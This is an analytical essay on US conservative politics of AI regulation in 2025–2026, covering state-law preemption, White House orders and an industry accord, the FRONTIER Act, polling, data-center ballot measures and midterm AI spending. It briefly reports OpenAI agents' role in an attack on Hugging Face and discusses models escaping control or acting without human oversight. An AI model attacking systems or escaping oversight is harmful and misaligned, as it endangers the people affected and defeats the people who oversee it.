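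In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban on state AI regulation to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop the ban.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee changed sides most visibly. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had criticized the ban. But on June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that would have spared some laws on children and artists, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have used that phrase to challenge almost any of those laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and sponsored an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom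 Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Blackburn objected that Tennessee would lose its protections and get nothing in return. Her aim was to protect children and musicians rather than to defend federalism as a principle. She said states needed their laws until Congress had passed preemptive laws of its own on children's safety and privacy. That December, she proposed a single federal rulebook for AI.

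Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, but failed again, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) notes. The moratorium also hurt later, narrower proposals. Joel Thayer told Broadband Breakfast that people now label any preemption "a gift to big tech" before seriously discussing what it would do.

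### Trump's order and the Republican states

The administration then tried to act without Congress. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program.

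A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding broadband money. The government could argue that a state's AI law interferes with interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though the ban mostly affected farmers in other states. Neil Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, wrote the opinion. The threat to withhold money was more immediate, but Congress had created the broadband program to connect homes and hadn't mentioned AI. Many of the places that need the money are also rural and vote Republican. Some MAGA Republicans opposed the order along with Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

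Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had already called preemption a subsidy to Big Tech, and he said an executive order couldn't override a state legislature. A week before Trump signed the order, DeSantis proposed an AI bill of rights that would let parents see their children's conversations with chatbots. He also wanted to let local governments refuse data centers. Governor Spencer Cox of Utah responded more gently, saying states had to help protect children and families while America kept its lead. Utah's office of AI policy, opened in 2024, can relax rules for companies testing new products, so Cox was defending an approach the industry could accept.

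Texas Republicans had written a lighter law, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, nine days before the Senate vote. It forbids companies to develop AI intended to encourage suicide or crime, and it gives them 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue. It also stops Texas cities from making their own AI rules. A Texas Republican who objects to federal preemption as an attack on local control therefore has to explain why the state may override its cities. He could say that the Constitution gives states a standing that cities don't have, but that doesn't support an argument that the government closest to the people should decide.

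The White House had more success with direct pressure than with the courts. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have given employees who exposed problems a right to sue. It cleared a state House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. One local primary can't show what voters thought of the bill, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning.

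The administration's effect on Colorado is harder to judge. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on notices. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis had disliked parts of the original law when he signed it and had asked legislators to revise it.

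In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The proposal also fell short of a statute. As of late November 2026, no court had endorsed either the task force's arguments or the commission's theory.

Even if federal law preempted every state AI law, states might still have considerable influence over AI, because it needs land and electricity. In August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott froze new connections between data centers and the state's grid after requests exceeded five times the grid's record peak demand, Broadband Breakfast reported. He did it to protect the grid, but a state that wanted to slow AI could use the same authority.

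### Who should check a frontier model

Several of the conservatives who fought preemption want the federal government to have more power over frontier models. Their proposals differ from the administration's mainly in who checks a developer's work and what happens if the developer refuses to cooperate.

| Measure | What developers would do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill (September 2025) | Take part in federal testing before deploying a model | The Energy Department | A fine of at least $1 million a day |
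| Humans First letter (May 2026) | Get approval before deploying a dangerous model | The government | The model stays off the market; any fine would depend on the order Trump wrote |
| Trump's executive order (June 2026) | Share models before release, if they choose to | The government | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to audits | Independent auditors | The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
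| White House accord (September 2026) | Keep internal controls, with an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor and the board | No legal penalty |

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed, would require companies to give federal testers whatever they asked for, including a model's code. But a company that cooperated fully could still deploy a model that had done badly on the tests. The testers would use what they learned to propose a permanent system to Congress.

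### The letter and two orders

Humans First sent its letter to Trump on May 15, 2026. The signers asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. They compared these measures to the controls on nuclear material and the certification of aircraft. They also worried about unreleased models that might be "used by the companies themselves", according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump*.

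Press reports described the signers as more than 60 Trump allies. The description fits Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer, the longtime Trump supporter who leads Humans First, but the signers also included around three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, and staff of AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The letter shows that the safety movement had found partners among Trump's supporters, but not how many Republican voters agreed.

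The signers asked for an executive order, which is a weak tool for this purpose. A president can tell federal agencies what to test and buy, but he generally needs a law from Congress to stop a company from selling a product. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 even to make developers report their tests. The next president would also inherit any approval system, and conservatives who remember Biden officials pressing social media companies might not want a Democratic White House deciding which chatbots Americans can use. The signers' best answer is their comparison with nuclear material, since few conservatives would oppose federal control of plutonium because a Democrat might one day exercise it.

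Even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Trump was preparing a milder order that would only invite companies to share their models, but on May 21 he called that off too, saying he didn't want to weaken America's lead.

Trump reversed the cancellation in early June, quietly signing a version that lets developers give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret* (2026). An earlier draft had specified 90 days. If Trump's allies in Silicon Valley were behind the cancellation, as many suspected, they won a short delay and a shorter review but didn't stop the policy. The signed version included neither the compulsory testing nor the compulsory approval that the letter's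 signers had asked for.

It was also hard to tell whether the voluntary system worked. In early September the White House still hadn't published its framework, and more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked to see it, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The July attack on Hugging Face also showed that a review timed to a model's release can come too late, because the attack involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

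### From "hoax" to accord

In his September posts, Trump went further than he had when explaining why he canceled the May order. He called the warnings themselves a hoax and argued that regulation would put America behind China, according to ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). But Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan and a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to slow AI development on national security grounds so that the government could catch up.

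On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

The accord's design resembles the way public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Enron had all of these before it collapsed in 2001, and the auditor it paid had approved its accounts. Congress responded with a law that required executives to certify the accounts personally, set prison terms for certifying false ones, and created a board to inspect auditors. The accord includes similar checks but not the penalties that Congress added. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish a company for breaking a public promise, but it would have to show that the promise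 had misled consumers, which is hard to do when the promise is vague.

The accord still goes further than the June order did, because an outside auditor would examine how a company controls its models. Republicans could also build on it by putting it into law, as Trump's former press secretary urged two days after the midterms in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer 2026). A statute could specify what the auditors must examine and what happens when a company fails an audit.

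On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI in general. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The other leaders whom Trump named are:

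- **Andrew Ferguson**, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.
- **Emil Michael**, the Pentagon official who defended its action against Anthropic.
- **Scott Kupor**, who runs the federal personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Marc Andreessen's firm.

Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Force. Trump told the Force to consult religious organizations and public interest groups as well as companies. This partly grants a 2025 request from Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who wanted an advisory council but got a promise that officials would consult people like them.

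The Force must report on AI's risks and on existing law within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027. In a television interview before the announcement, Clayton had already rejected a pause and said that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Hawley is backing a liability bill partly because it isn't settled whether AI software counts as a product.

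Clayton also compared AI to aviation, where he said the country had promoted the industry and safety at the same time. Congress did this in 1926 by requiring the government to license pilots and certify aircraft before they carried paying passengers. Leaders of the young industry supported the law because they thought it would make people willing to fly. This history supports the letter that Bannon signed more than it supports the accord.

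### The FRONTIER Act

The most substantial Republican bill on frontier models comes from Representative Jay Obernolte of California, who has a graduate degree in AI. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered so many subjects that it might have needed approval from eight House committees, so they split it up. Its rules for the largest models became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and others. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Franklin as saying the bill covers "only the handful of companies" with the most advanced models.

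The June draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to destroying more than $1 billion in property. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack, or by taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. The last possibility matters for AGI because it covers damage nobody intended. Under the draft, licensed auditors would inspect the largest developers every six months, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

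The quality of the audits would depend on details that nobody has settled. Fiefia told the December panel that Utah legislators were asking how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers said that lawmakers first have to decide what an AI audit measures. Engineers don't yet have a standard test for whether a model would try to escape control, whereas accountants have had generations to agree on what counts as revenue.

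The FRONTIER Act's strongest provision is an emergency power. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A company therefore couldn't avoid the power by keeping a dangerous model to itself. The rival AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is weaker on this point. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others and exempts incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents'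 role in the Hugging Face attack, but it would probably not have covered that attack.

The emergency power still puts the burden of proof on the government, which is the reverse of Brad Littlejohn's rule. A company could go on training an AGI until the secretary found that disaster was imminent, and by then it might be too late to intervene. The secretary also works for the president, so the power might never be used under a president who calls the danger a hoax.

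### A floor or a ceiling

The FRONTIER Act was also meant to revive preemption in a form that Congress might accept. The June draft would have blocked state laws on how companies build models for a period of three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the freeze. Fiefia later told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The narrower July bill would have barred new state obligations on developers only in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Those were the main subjects of Fiefia's bill, so a House Republican was proposing federal rules much like the state rules that a Republican White House had opposed in Utah.

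Under this version, conservatives who supported a national market would get one standard, and those worried about catastrophe would get rules to replace the state laws they lost. The 2025 moratorium had offered no such rules. Evan Swarztrauber, a Republican technology consultant, told Broadband Breakfast in October that Congress wouldn't pass broad preemption but might accept it for safety testing alone.

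The midterms upset that bargain by giving Democrats control of both houses from January. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would turn the ceiling into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. It would also make companies disclose more about recursive self-improvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes by December 1, according to Lau and colleagues. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the bill was still being renegotiated at the start of December.

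Under a federal floor, developers would still have to follow California's rules wherever those were stricter, so the industry would lose most of what it wanted from the bill. It could also be hard to tell which law was stricter. If a state required companies to publish their entire safety plans, while federal law let them keep some parts secret but sent in auditors, someone would have to decide whether the state law was more protective. Some conservatives favor a floor anyway. In September 2026, the Institute for Family Studies joined several mostly progressive groups in asking senators for binding federal standards that states could exceed.

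Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. To override him, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted with them. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, treats this constraint as an opening for light rules. Blair Levin, a telecommunications lawyer who worked in Democratic administrations, expects a deadlock, because Democrats won't pass broad preemption and Trump won't sign a bill that leaves state laws in place.

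That would mean frontier AI was subject only to voluntary commitments at the federal level and binding rules in a few states, most of them run by Democrats. Fiefia doubts that Congress will pass a comprehensive law within a year. His own bill died in the Utah senate, but he will be a member of that chamber in 2027 and plans to reintroduce it then.

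## Conservative voters and the 2026 midterms

Republican voters are wary of AI, and most of them don't want a data center nearby. Pollsters seldom ask them about AGI, so their views on it are much less well known. Most of them still voted Republican in November 2026, when their party lost badly.

### What Republicans tell pollsters

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned, and about 10 percent in each party were more excited, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* (2026). Republicans had clearly been more worried than Democrats in 2021, and the gap closed mainly because Democrats became more worried.

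In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, or develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. About four in five Republicans chose the rules. The White House took nearly the opposite position at the time, and House Republicans voted for the ten-year ban on state AI laws a few weeks later.

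But Gallup made the choice easy by describing the rules as being about safety, which few people oppose, and by not mentioning China. A Republican told that the rules might let China catch up could well have answered differently.

Other pollsters have asked all adults or all registered voters about AI, with quite different results:

| Pollster | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
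| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Should superintelligence wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable? | 64% yes |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Is the government doing enough to regulate AI? | 74% no, 13% yes |
| Marquette, September 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | About two-thirds bad |
| CNBC, 2026 | Should companies pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules? | 52% pause, 32% continue |

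ABC News reported the Quinnipiac and Marquette results, and UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reported CNBC's. The polls took place at different times, so wording can't explain all the differences. Still, support seems lower for proposals with greater drawbacks. A voter gives up nothing by saying that the government should do more, but a pause might delay a product he uses or help a rival country.

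People also rate AI itself more favorably than its effects on society. About half of Americans viewed AI favorably in 2026 polling by Data for Progress, a progressive group, but two-thirds told Marquette that it was bad for society. Some people presumably like using chatbots but worry about how they affect others.

Only two of the questions in the table are about anything close to AGI. The Future of Life Institute asked about superintelligence by name, but it campaigns against superintelligence and chose the wording. CNBC asked about "advanced AI", which a respondent could take to mean an AI that escapes human control or the next version of ChatGPT. Someone who wants a pause may be thinking about jobs or schoolwork. These polls are therefore good evidence that Americans want more caution, but they do little to show that Americans fear losing control of AI.

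### Conservatism and attitudes to AI

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers had found a link between conservatism and distrust of AI. In five survey experiments published in 2021, Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward studied how comfortable people were with AI that drives cars, diagnoses diseases or gives legal advice. More conservative people were less comfortable with it and trusted it less, which Castelo and Ward attributed to their seeing AI as more dangerous.

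Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults about six uses of AI and looked at cultural values instead of party. Individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and skepticism about technology all helped predict attitudes. People who expected more benefit from AI were more willing to see it used, but this had no such effect on their views about regulating it. If that still holds, Andreessen's promise of cures might persuade a conservative to welcome medical AI without persuading him to oppose rules for it.

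Both teams collected their data when AI was a less partisan subject and few people had talked to a chatbot. Their findings help explain why the White House couldn't count on conservative voters to share its enthusiasm. They don't show how those voters would react once Trump had taken a side, and partisans often adopt their leaders' views. In another Pew question from 2025, a majority of Republicans but well under half of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. That difference probably had more to do with who was president than with AI.

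### Data centers

Voters have firmer views on data centers. In May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center in their own community. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that opposition reached 76 percent in NBC's exit poll.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data center in their area, though they still voted mostly for Republican candidates. In the states CBS examined, majorities opposed new data centers in rural areas as well as in cities and suburbs.

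Republican politicians disagreed with these voters, most of all on data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on several AI subjects. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

Opposing a data center is very different from opposing AGI. In CBS's earlier polling, respondents worried mostly about the environment and local resources, though more expected data centers to help tax revenue than to hurt it. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says the main worry is higher electricity prices. A voter with that worry would be satisfied if the company built its own power plant, regardless of what it trained in the data center.

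Some people connect data centers with their broader views of AI. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican who managed Senator John Cornyn's 2014 campaign and now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent both voters' "fear and angst" about AI taking their jobs and rising energy prices. He may be right about many voters, but his organization has a reason to want local anger about electricity to count as support for AI safety.

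### Forty-one local votes

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, nearly half of them in Ohio. Most proposed bans, moratoriums or stricter zoning. By Gage's count, the industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Reason says it won two. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. The counts differ slightly, but the result was lopsided by any of them.

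The towns that voted weren't typical, because a measure usually gets on the ballot when a company wants to build there or residents have organized against it. The results can't be projected onto the whole country, but they do suggest that people meant what they told Gallup, and a vote is better evidence of that than a phone answer.

President Trump made data centers a harder issue for Republican candidates. In August he wrote that communities opposing them "want to be backwards and poor". Several Republicans distanced themselves from him. Mike Rogers, the Senate nominee in Michigan who wanted to slow AI development, also proposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers in the state. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who had welcomed data centers as lieutenant governor, sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for the centers' grid costs. Governor Greg Abbott, who had said in 2025 that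 Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing new permits for data centers.

All three lost. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause existed "in name only" and promised a real moratorium. Democrats who took hard lines on data centers also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

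These Republicans may have changed their minds about data centers too late for voters to believe them. But voters may have been angry about something else, in which case an earlier change would not have saved the Republicans either.

### What the AI money bought

Two large networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants a single, light federal standard, while Public First wants stricter rules for frontier developers. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make support for the AI industry a liability, mostly for Republicans. The Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage classes as a pro-AI ally of Leading the Future despite its socially conservative membership, spent money on three Republican Senate candidates.

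Estimates of the spending vary with what they include. Gage uses a tracker that collects Federal Election Commission filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. By November 6 it showed $72.3 million in independent spending by AI-focused super PACs, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted tougher rules. NDTV Profit gives higher totals for the two main networks, probably because it counts spending outside federal races. Leading the Future, for example, spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida.

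| Group | Reported spending | Republicans in contested general elections |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Backed Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina); all lost |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | Backed Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama) and Scott Singer (Florida), who lost, and Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate), who won |
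| Alliance for a Better Future | About $2 million on three Senate races | Backed Susan Collins (Maine), Mike Rogers (Michigan) and Ashley Hinson (Iowa); all lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | More than $2 million | Opposed nine Republicans; all lost |

Leading the Future can claim the best record overall, since 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of its candidates were running in safe seats and would have won without help. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly attacked Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so their perfect record doesn't show that the attacks worked.

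Most of the money went to primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an Intercept analysis, which found that the two biggest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. This is a sensible way to influence Republicans, because in a safe district the primary decides who goes to Congress and few people vote in it. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, all of whom won their primaries or reached a runoff.

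Those victories don't show that Republican primary voters wanted lighter rules for AI. Curi (2026) points out in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two networks' ads mostly avoided the subject. The money didn't always secure candidates' agreement either. Donalds came out in favor of state AI regulation after Leading the Future paid for ads supporting him.

Financial Express reports that Newsweek, using filings through the third quarter, found that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats. AI-skeptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

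### Data Center Darline

If AI made Republicans lose a major race, it was probably the one in South Carolina. Darline Graham had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's seat in July. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." Groups linked to Leading the Future then spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million supporting her, depending on the count. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and accused her of serving her donors.

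Graham lost South Carolina with 46.5 percent of the vote, though Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024. A rough calculation suggests that the national swing toward the Democrats doesn't fully explain his loss. According to KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big* (2026), women moved 13 points toward the Democrats between 2024 and 2026, and men moved 16. If South Carolina had moved by the average of about 14 points, Graham would still have won by about 4.

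Something else hurt her, and data centers are a reasonable guess, but one race isn't enough to confirm it. She was also a newcomer with almost no record, and Andrews attacked her as the choice of Washington insiders. An experienced senator with the same views on data centers might have survived, as Ricketts did in Nebraska with the support of a group on the other side of the AI fight.

### Working through the exit poll

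The most quoted evidence that AI mattered nationally is NBC's exit poll, in which 23 percent of voters called AI data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Together, these 56 percent of voters favored Democrats by 65 to 33. Some accounts, including Gage's, describe the question as covering AI as well as data centers.

Combining the poll with an estimate of the national result gives shares of each party's vote. KJZZ reports that Democrats won women by 19 points and men by 2. Since slightly more than half of voters are usually women, Democrats must have won by about 11 points overall, roughly 55 to 44 percent. Multiplying 56 percent by 65 percent and by 33 percent gives the first row of this table, and subtracting those products from 55 and 44 percent gives the second.

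| | All voters | Voted Democratic | Voted Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called it crucial or a major factor | 56% | 36% | 18% |
| Did not | 44% | 19% | 26% |
| Total | 100% | 55% | 44% |

About two-thirds of Democratic voters said AI data centers weighed heavily on their vote, as did about 42 percent of Republican voters. Voters who did not give the issue much weight favored Republicans by roughly 58 to 42, but this does not by itself show that AI won the election for Democrats.

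That conclusion doesn't follow, because the poll doesn't show how the same people would have voted if nobody had mentioned data centers. If AI changed no votes and the 56 percent moved toward the Democrats by the same 14 points as the country, they would have favored Democrats by 18 points in 2024 and by 32 in 2026, the margin in the exit poll. If they had instead been evenly divided in 2024, they would have moved by 32 points, and AI would be a likely cause. The exit poll is consistent with both possibilities, but pollsters could tell them apart by interviewing the same voters before and after the campaign.

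Many of the 56 percent were probably Democrats already. Their party's candidates had spent months attacking data centers, and loyal voters tend to call their party's themes important. The question also didn't distinguish supporters of data centers from opponents, so a builder who wanted the construction work could have called the issue crucial too. Respondents could call any number of issues crucial. When NBC asked voters in October to name the single most important issue facing the country, only 3 percent chose AI data centers.

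Voters had many other reasons to vote against Republicans. According to CBS News (2026), most said Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration policy had gone too far, and military action against Iran was wrong. More voters said their finances had worsened over two years, and those voters favored Democrats. Latinos moved 21 points toward Democratic House candidates, a shift KJZZ connects to prices and deportations.

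Reason replies that data centers are part of the price issue, because voters blame them for their electricity bills. This is plausible, and it would make the 3 percent figure an underestimate and the election less of a verdict on AI. A Republican who lost because of electricity bills could respond to voters by making data centers pay for the grid, without any new rules for frontier models.

Other evidence has similar gaps. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known the next day had pro-AI records. But many Republican legislators have such records, and Newsweek didn't compare the losers with Republicans who survived in equally competitive districts. Climate Power, an advocacy group, says that voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge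 on data center* (2026). But people who have just voted for a party usually say they prefer it on most subjects.

Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the ads no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult districts may also have been more likely to try the ads, so the comparison doesn't prove that the message failed, but it is some evidence against the claim that the message won the House.

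### The Republican argument since

Two days after the election, Spicer told Republicans that they had lost the argument over AI safety. He thinks they could win it by 2028 if they put Trump's White House accord into law. The law would give the party something to offer the three-quarters of Americans who want the government to do more. It would do little for people who voted against a data center in Ohio, because the accord covers how companies supervise their models, not where they build or what they pay for power. Republicans would also have to take credit for addressing a danger that Trump had called a hoax two months earlier.

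The libertarian magazine Reason argued that Trump was right about the benefits of data centers and that voters had punished him for his position. Free-market conservatives who agree have to persuade the public or accept losing elections over the issue.

Leading the Future conceded little. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Most bills do need that many votes to end debate, so the network's opponents will have to win over some Republicans. According to Gage, Leading the Future finished the cycle with more than $20 million unspent and says it is planning for 2028.

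Vice President Vance may run for president in 2028, and he has been trying out positions on AI. In September, Galbraith described his stance as a half-skeptical act and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism, but advised readers not to believe it (*Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, 2026). Half-skepticism has advantages for Vance because he needs both the populists and the technology investors.

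The day after the midterms, Vance wrote on X, "The reason we lost is the war," and did not blame AI. On December 1, at Samford University, a Baptist-affiliated college in Alabama, he did not mention Iran and said that voters had seen too many Republicans as "indifferent to their struggles", according to The Straits Times' *Vance tells Republicans to ‘stop licking our wounds’ after losses*.

In the same speech he played down two common worries about AI, that foreigners will steal it and that it will replace large numbers of workers. He said these "distract us from much more important questions about superintelligence". He then complained that nearly all the developers who build values into AI models are very secular and very progressive. He promised that "no robot" would take away Americans' right to speak freely.

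Vance used "superintelligence" loosely, since he was talking about the politics of existing models. He had made the same complaint about ideological bias almost two years earlier, in Paris. Such bias is a fair subject for conservatives, but a chatbot's progressive opinions don't take away anyone's right to speak, and giving it conservative opinions would not ensure that its developer could control it.

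His choice of subject probably makes sense inside the party, because he can attack progressive engineers without contradicting Trump or asking anyone to stop building data centers. It fits less well with the rest of the speech, in which he told Republicans to take economic insecurity seriously, then treated the fear of losing a job to AI as a distraction.
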